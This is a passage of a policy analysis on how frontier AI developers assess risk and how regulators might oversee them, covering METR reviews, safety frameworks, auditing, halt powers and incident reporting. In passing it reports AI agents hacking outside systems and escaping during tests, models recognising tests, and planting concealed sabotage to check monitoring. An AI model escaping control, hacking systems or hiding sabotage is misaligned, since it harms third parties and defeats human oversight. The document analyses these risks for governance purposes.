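The public can check less of the latest work than the earlier reviews might suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to list what it could not discuss.

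Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the full report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The commercial reason is believable, and publishing methods for faster AI research might itself increase the risk. But the committee might have read the evidence in confidence, and White did not explain in the letter why that was impossible.

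### Comparing companies

Anthropic's reports show how one company argues. To compare companies, reviewers have mostly had to rely on their safety frameworks.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025, describes what these frameworks share. They typically name capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards and set out how the company will protect model weights, how it will limit misuse, and when it will test its models. Many also describe conditions for stopping a release or further development. The comparison shows what has become normal practice, but it does not grade the companies.

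In late 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practice from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Nearly all of the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or to specify a level of capability at which they would pause development.

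The score of 52% for the best practices of all the companies combined probably means both that the whole industry is far behind and that SaferAI's standard requires things nobody yet knows how to do. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail because they have records of thousands of valves, but nobody has comparable records of models trying to deceive their developers. That excuses some imprecision about probabilities, but a company doesn't need such records to decide when it would pause.

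The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the institute organised public documents and companies' questionnaire answers into 35 indicators. A panel of independent experts then graded eight companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent catastrophe from much more capable systems.

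The grades depend on what the panel thinks an A requires. The institute called for a pause in training the most powerful models in 2023 and for a ban on developing superintelligence in 2025, so its standard may be stricter than a legislator's. Its ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than the grades. But Anthropic shared first place while its filters were failing to cover contractors, and graders working mainly from published documents could hardly have known this.

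SaferAI and the institute published these results before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so they mostly graded voluntary promises. The results do not show whether the companies now comply with SB 53 or the EU code.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and whether such agents might run without their developer's authorisation. Unless the report notes otherwise, none of the companies withheld information important to METR's conclusions, in contrast to the redactions that followed in November.

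After this pilot, METR (2026) argued for assessing a whole company periodically instead of writing a report for each new model. The case of Anthropic's Model 2 supports this approach, because a report written only at a model's release would never have covered it, even though staff could give it access to sensitive systems.

### Releases that changed

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because it thought the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. Two months later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

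The concern had a basis. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found that Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. Its practical advantage in finding flaws was less clear.

This is the clearest case so far in which a developer's findings about a model changed who could use it. The company restricted access, gave defenders time to prepare, and added a safeguard before the general release. However, hacking by customers is not one of the dangers that Anthropic's Risk Reports rate, so the decision seems to have come from testing the model's abilities rather than from the longer reports.

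Anthropic may also have had other reasons for the delay. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defends the company by counting the delay among the safety measures that cost it a lot commercially. Mowshowitz accepts that these measures were expensive, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

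Accidents have also changed developers' plans. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, after one of its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed a model release that week, citing a safety review. The slowdown might have been a sensible precaution before the accident.

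### The promise to pause

Anthropic's framework used to contain a firmer commitment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier framework defined capability levels and the safeguards each level would require to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic had also committed to pausing development if it could not meet those requirements.

Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that approach. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that Anthropic had abandoned its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

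Amodei's argument is reasonable, since a pause by one company may do little good if less careful competitors carry on. But that was also true when Anthropic made the promise, and a promise to stop has little value unless the company keeps it when stopping would hurt its business. Anthropic dropped the promise before any regulator or court had tested it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, and provides for regular Risk Reports with external review. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's assessments comes from those reports. Under the new policy, the company publishes more about its assessments, but the findings would oblige it to do less.

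Calvin also criticised Anthropic for writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" to comply with SB 53. He considered it weaker and said it contained no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Having two documents lets a company keep its enforceable promises modest and put the ambitious ones in a voluntary policy. Amodei defended the compliance framework on the same grounds of flexibility.

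### Reviewers whom the developer admits

Anthropic decides which outsiders see its internal evidence. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei compared embedded evaluators such as METR's to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

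The objection about authority is hard to answer, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The objection about independence is weaker, because five weeks after Gyges wrote, METR sharply criticised Anthropic's report even though the company could have vetoed the review. Most of the accounting firms that audited platforms were more cautious, despite having a legal right to the evidence. Still, social ties could affect which questions METR thinks to ask, and outsiders could not detect that from its reports.

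Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to investigate the risks and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the evaluators. Six weeks later, METR had to publish its study of Anthropic's research without most of its best evidence.

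The evidence also covers very few companies. Anthropic's failures are better known than its competitors' partly because it publishes more about them. No comparable series of outside reviews exists for xAI or the Chinese developers. If a developer published only a short summary, readers would have no way to learn that its filters had been off for eleven months.

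## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

Ofcom's review of platforms gave reason to expect failures like Anthropic's missing filters. A developer that doesn't check its safeguards has much the same problem as a platform that doesn't, and the same remedies should work.

The comparison also holds for harms that AI models cause often. If Halden's chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users to harm themselves, Halden can sample conversations and count the bad answers, much as Tarn can count diet videos. The comparison is weaker for the dangers that frontier AI laws mainly address, such as a biological attack or a model that escapes human control.

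### What a clean record proves

Ofcom can survey children about harmful content because most of them have seen some. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so regulators have nothing similar to count and could easily mistake a few years without one for a sign that regulation is working.

Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, independently of one another. Three years give 15 chances for something to go wrong, and the probability that nothing does is

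0.99^15 ≈ 0.86

The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger risk.

| Yearly chance for each of five developers | Chance of three years without a catastrophe | Chance of at least one within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 5% |
| 1% | 86% | 39% |
| 5% | 46% | 92% |

Someone who starts out thinking that each developer's yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% should still, after five developers go three years without a failure, give the higher figure a 47% chance. The five developers would need about 60 years without a failure to rule out a 1% yearly risk with 95% confidence. Developers also use similar methods, so they may share blind spots. If all five would fail together or not at all, three years provide only three chances to see a failure, and the probability of a clean record at a 1% yearly risk rises to 97%.

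Near misses are more informative. Suppose one in every 50 serious escapes by a model led to a catastrophe. A 1% yearly risk of catastrophe at each developer would then imply seven or eight escapes among the five developers over three years, and the chance of seeing none would be below 0.1%. Nobody knows whether the real ratio is one in 50 or one in 50,000, so counting escapes can show whether they are becoming more common but not how likely a catastrophe is.

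The legal definition of an incident therefore matters. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The FRONTIER Act (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would count any loss of control of a frontier model, which would produce much better data.

### Danger before release

A new ranking model cannot harm Tarn's users until Tarn switches it on, but Halden's model can break into somebody's network during a test, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also warns that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up research, with broad permissions and out of regulators' sight.

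Before a model's release, there are no public complaints and few users to sample, so the assessment depends more on tests, which the model may recognise as tests. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that dangerous abilities can also appear unexpectedly, so a developer cannot list them all in advance. Mistakes are also harder to undo. Tarn can go back to its old feed in an afternoon, but Halden cannot retrieve model weights that it has published or that a thief has copied.

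### A handful of developers

Ofcom supervises more than 100,000 services, while the EU's AI Office sent its first questions to a few dozen companies. A regulator overseeing so few firms could read every assessment in full and get to know each developer's systems. It would still depend on those firms for much of its knowledge, because they employ many of the leading researchers and control access to the models.

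Having few firms also makes it harder to find out whether the law works. Bennear estimated what planning laws achieved by comparing 31,000 factories, which nobody can do with five developers.

A regulator's information also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's August report described the models the company had in mid-July, and METR published its review of the misalignment section three months after that date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when one of them no longer holds. If an auditor approved Halden's model on the assumption that it had no internet access, the approval would end the day Halden connected it.

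### Leashes and principles

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) classifies nearly all Western AI regulation so far as management-based. Cary Coglianese, who helped name that approach, and the computer scientist Colton Crum defend it for AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They argue that guardrails work only if the regulator can predict the path a technology will take, and that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for that. A leash, their metaphor for management-based regulation, gives developers more freedom but protects people only while someone is actively overseeing those developers.

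Coglianese and Crum would regulate some developers more strictly than others. A developer whose earlier model leaked sensitive information might have to monitor its models more often or get the regulator's approval for its safety plan. They accept fixed rules where the right response is already known, such as making a chatbot offer a crisis hotline to a user who asks how to harm themselves. They also expect that, without audits, some firms will write plans only for show.

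They cite lower toxic emissions under planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after the US required food safety plans. Both harms are common enough to count, so this evidence better supports a duty covering everyday chatbot harms than one covering catastrophes. Their argument from variety also fits the thousands of companies that use AI better than the few that build frontier models, whose products closely resemble one another.

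For the few frontier AI developers, limited knowledge of what works is a better reason to avoid detailed rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, because many safety practices are too new to prescribe. Regulators would add rules as those practices mature, though some could come immediately, such as a list of the information that developers must report.

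The proposal depends on close supervision. Schuett and colleagues suggest that developers might submit a safety case before each deployment, and that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. They list seven assumptions behind their advice and concede that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong.

One assumption is that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty, which seems safe to assume of such large companies. Another is that officials can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules, but the evidence for this is mixed. Ofcom noticed when platforms lacked evidence for their ratings. However, American meat inspectors could not tell whether a safety plan was any good, and METR's specialists could not be confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

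American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order, according to Schuett and colleagues, starting with concrete rules from in-house experts and later moving towards principles. Governments have much less in-house expertise in frontier AI. If legislators adopt the principles but don't hire the supervisors, developers will mostly supervise themselves.

### Two definitions of systemic risk

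*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that the EU's Digital Services Act handles systemic risk better than its AI Act. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must assess its systemic risks as long as it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act instead ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models.

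If several rivals overtake Halden's leading model next year, the danger it poses may no longer count as systemic because less advanced models will share it, even if its users and dangerous abilities stay the same. Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may have practical reasons to limit duties to the largest models, such as sparing small companies. But they object to building that limit into the definition of the risk, since image models far from the frontier have already produced sexualised pictures of real people on a large scale.

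They also criticise the EU code for leaving discrimination and false information off its list of specified risks, and want companies to assess a model together with the platform that distributes it. The case of Grok on X strongly supports joint assessment. The argument for a longer list is less convincing, because platforms already report on a broad list of risks, and their reports run to hundreds of pages with little evidence.

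Assessing one company at a time can also miss risks that several companies create together. Halden might truthfully say that its model adds little danger because four rivals already offer similar help with hacking, and each rival could say the same. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found little stable scientific consensus on how to manage such risks. An April version of their paper, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, lists the accumulation of risk across companies as an unsolved problem, along with how to tie the limit of acceptable risk to actual harm.

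### Liability and better records

Kierans and colleagues would rely more on the courts, helped by better records. They cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Common practice did not excuse the lack of one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, Halden could not defend a missing safeguard by showing that none of its rivals had it either.

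They also draw on research into Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance concealed "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. To discourage this in AI, they want developers to record their trade-offs and the reasons for them. A federal body could certify good practice, and a cap on liability, like the one American nuclear operators have had since 1957, might persuade developers to take part.

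The records are a good idea, since a court or regulator could use them to find out what a company knew. The cap is harder to defend. Even without a cap, a catastrophe could cost more than any developer could pay, and a cap would leave more of the loss with the public.

Liability has some advantages over regulation. As van der Merwe and colleagues note, it can encourage companies to do more than the rules require, and many separate courts are harder to lobby than one agency. But a victim of bank fraud may never learn that the thief used AI, and a manipulated election may leave nobody with an injury a court can compensate.

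### Licences, fixed limits and rules on uses

Some scholars would require developers to get permission in advance. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) bases its proposal on the licensing of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power, and would have developers make a safety case before development begins. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but an official would have to judge a model that does not exist yet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more gradual path, in which companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each one, and perhaps eventually need approval.

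OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the political climate in Washington has since changed. Even so, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025 would require developers to take part in government testing and fine those that refuse at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the test results would help officials design licensing procedures.

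Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, prefers fixed limits. The regulator would define each level of risk by concrete examples of what a model can do, and decide in advance what developers must do at each level. A level 3 model, for instance, would be one that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and its developer could not release it without mitigations that reduced the real-world risk to "medium". This would make companies easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide what counts as medium.

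*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends regulating AI applications and their effects instead of the model. It argues that the uses of a general-purpose model have little in common except technical features such as its size, so rules for the model end up broad but shallow. Regulating applications works well for a hiring tool, but not for a model that escapes during a test, before anyone has applied it to anything.

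Another objection is that one country's rules may achieve little alone. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) supports tailored regulation of frontier AI in the UK, but warns that overly strict rules could deny British people the technology's benefits without significantly reducing the global risk. This is a good reason to coordinate with other countries, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because a national regulator can at least make companies disclose what they know.

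Legislators who choose a duty to assess risk must still decide how to design it. Experience with online platforms is a better guide to some of those decisions than to others.

### Minimum contents

There is direct evidence for requiring a list of risks. UK platforms overlooked harms that their own rules didn't mention, and EU platforms rated risks on scales that couldn't be compared. The EU's AI code already has a list, but it lets each developer set its own thresholds. If Halden's model and a rival's both score 44% on the same hacking test, Halden's ten-point safety margin puts its model in the higher tier, while the rival, if it uses no margin, can treat its equally capable model as less dangerous.

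A regulator could also require some common tests. Ayobami points to American banks, which designed their own stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis. Under a 2010 law, the Federal Reserve began to set the economic scenarios, while banks could still use their own models to estimate losses. An AI regulator could similarly specify which attack to simulate and the minimum effort to put into it, and let developers add their own tests.

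The regulator would have to replace these tests often, because models outgrow them within months and developers may train for tests they know. Another long-standing objection is that a template encourages copying. Requiring a section on dangers outside the list might help if officials read it. Platforms' experience suggests that required contents make assessments more complete and easier to compare, but any gain in AI safety is an inference.

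### A burden of proof for low ratings

Regulators could require developers to rate a risk as high until they have evidence for a lower rating. Ofcom's guidance already takes a similar approach to grooming, and British workplace law requires employers to prove that they could not reasonably have done more. There is plenty of evidence that companies overlook problems. Platforms assumed that harm they had not detected did not exist, and Anthropic missed a break-in for months. It is less certain that putting the burden of proof on companies would solve this.

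The developer should have to show that its methods would detect a dangerous model. It could train some models to conceal sabotage, mix them with ordinary ones, and report how many its testers caught. In the earlier example, a "low" rating was weak evidence because the methods would give that rating 80% of the time when the risk was higher. If they gave a "low" rating in only 20% of such cases, that rating would reduce the estimated chance of a higher risk from 20% to 5%.

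These experiments would be expensive, and sabotage that researchers plant may be easier to find than sabotage that arises by accident. Perhaps no developer could meet the standard for very capable models, so every rating would stay high and be less useful for deciding what to release. Even then, admitting that nobody knows the risk would be better than publishing a "low" rating that the tests cannot support.

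### Assessment before release and internal use

The Grok case showed the harm that can follow when a company adds a powerful feature to a platform with no published sign that it assessed the risk first. The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic showed that an assessment just before release can come too late. These cases are good evidence about when harm can occur, but they don't prove that an earlier assessment would have prevented it.

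Lawmakers have begun to address developers' internal use of their own models. SB 53 requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would also require developers' published frameworks to cover decisions about internal use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Researchers constantly produce new versions of a model, so a full assessment of each one would badly slow their work, including their safety work. One solution is to tie assessments to what the model is allowed to do. Halden's staff could let a new version answer questions after a short check, but would need a full assessment before letting it edit the company's security software or start training runs by itself. Nobody has tested this arrangement, and officials would struggle to tell whether Halden followed it. They would need access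 to the company's logs, and staff who report violations would need legal protection.

### A named officer

Naming a responsible officer puts almost no burden on a developer and gives the regulator somebody to question. However, Anthropic had such an officer and still missed the gap in its filters, so naming one may achieve as little as California's penalties for missing safety documents did.

The role would be more useful if the officer had to sign specific statements, such as one giving the share of last month's conversations that passed through the filters. The officer could not honestly sign that statement unless somebody had counted the conversations. This remedy is inferred from how the filter gap arose and has not been tested. The company might also blame the officer for the chief executive's decisions, so the officer should be able to report directly to the board and the regulator.

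### Publication with limited redaction

Publishing the EU platforms' reports let outsiders find faults that the companies had not discussed, such as YouTube's reversal of half the moderation decisions that users complained about. This is good evidence that publication helps critics, but the evidence that it improves companies is much weaker, since ECNL found no meaningful improvement over three rounds.

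Some information should stay secret, such as the questions on which a model gave useful advice about making a virus. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone is not enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They would give the full audit report to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else.

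Commercial secrets are harder to judge. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence on AI research to avoid helping its competitors. A law could require developers to give the regulator everything and justify each cut in the public version. An independent reviewer could also state whether the missing material made the risk look better or worse, as METR did in October. The main objection is that staff will write less candidly if critics, rivals and lawyers may read their work. Penalties for leaving out known risks would reduce this problem but not remove it.

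### Auditors the developer does not choose

X received a critical audit, declined to follow its main recommendations and hired another firm. This is the clearest evidence against letting companies choose their auditors, although one case cannot show how often companies replace their auditors after a critical audit. The regulator could instead collect a fee from each developer and assign the auditor. No law has applied this approach to frontier AI, so its benefits can only be inferred.

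Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and urge work on other ways to pay for audits. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Legislators have been slower to act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* found in June 2026 that the frontier laws of California and New York did not require outside audits, but that an Illinois measure awaiting the governor's signature did.

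The main problem is that very few people are qualified to audit AI developers. A regulator that assigned auditors today might have to choose between a large accounting firm with little knowledge of AI and a small specialist group whose staff know the developers socially. Even a good auditor could miss deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and think the two highest are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

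### Power to halt

A fine cannot adequately deter a company if the damage could exceed everything the company owns, so a regulator needs a way to stop a dangerous model before it causes harm. Companies may not stop voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause. The Commission says it can already restrict or recall a model in extreme cases. Whitford (2026) reports in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* that the FRONTIER Act would let the US Department of Commerce suspend a model's deployment by emergency order.

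Governments have little experience with such powers. Coglianese and Crum mention that Italy's data protection regulator initially banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban shows that a government can block a chatbot, but not that officials can recognise a catastrophic risk in time.

A mistaken halt could also do harm, because hospitals, businesses and security teams may depend on the model. Suppose a one-month halt costs the public $1 billion and the feared catastrophe would cost $500 billion. The halt is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points, but nobody can measure a risk that precisely.

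Officials would therefore do better to base most halts on failures they can verify. They could suspend a model if its developer skipped the assessment, hid a serious incident or could not show that its monitoring worked. A suspension order should be able to cover internal use, and a court should review it quickly. The order could not recall weights that others had already copied, which is a strong reason to assess a model before its developer publishes the weights.

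### Codes without a full safe harbour

The UK's safe harbour lets a platform record a serious risk, adopt every measure in Ofcom's codes and do nothing more about that risk. The same rule would be a bigger mistake for frontier AI, because models change within months and a code will always miss some of their dangers. Following a code should count in a developer's favour, but the developer should still have to act on any dangers it has found that the code doesn't cover.

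This argument rests mainly on the design of the UK law. Ofcom found no significant fall in children's exposure to harmful content under the codes, but nobody has compared similar platforms with and without a safe harbour, so the safe harbour's effect is unknown.

The drawback is uncertainty, which is partly why Meta refused to sign the EU code. More seriously, developers may avoid looking for dangers if finding one creates a duty to fix it. Standardized tests and independent auditors would make that harder. The law could also protect developers that follow the code from penalties for dangers they could not reasonably have found, but not for dangers that appeared in their own test results. Regulators could then follow Schuett and colleagues' proposal to add rules to the code as testing improves, without making everything outside the code optional.
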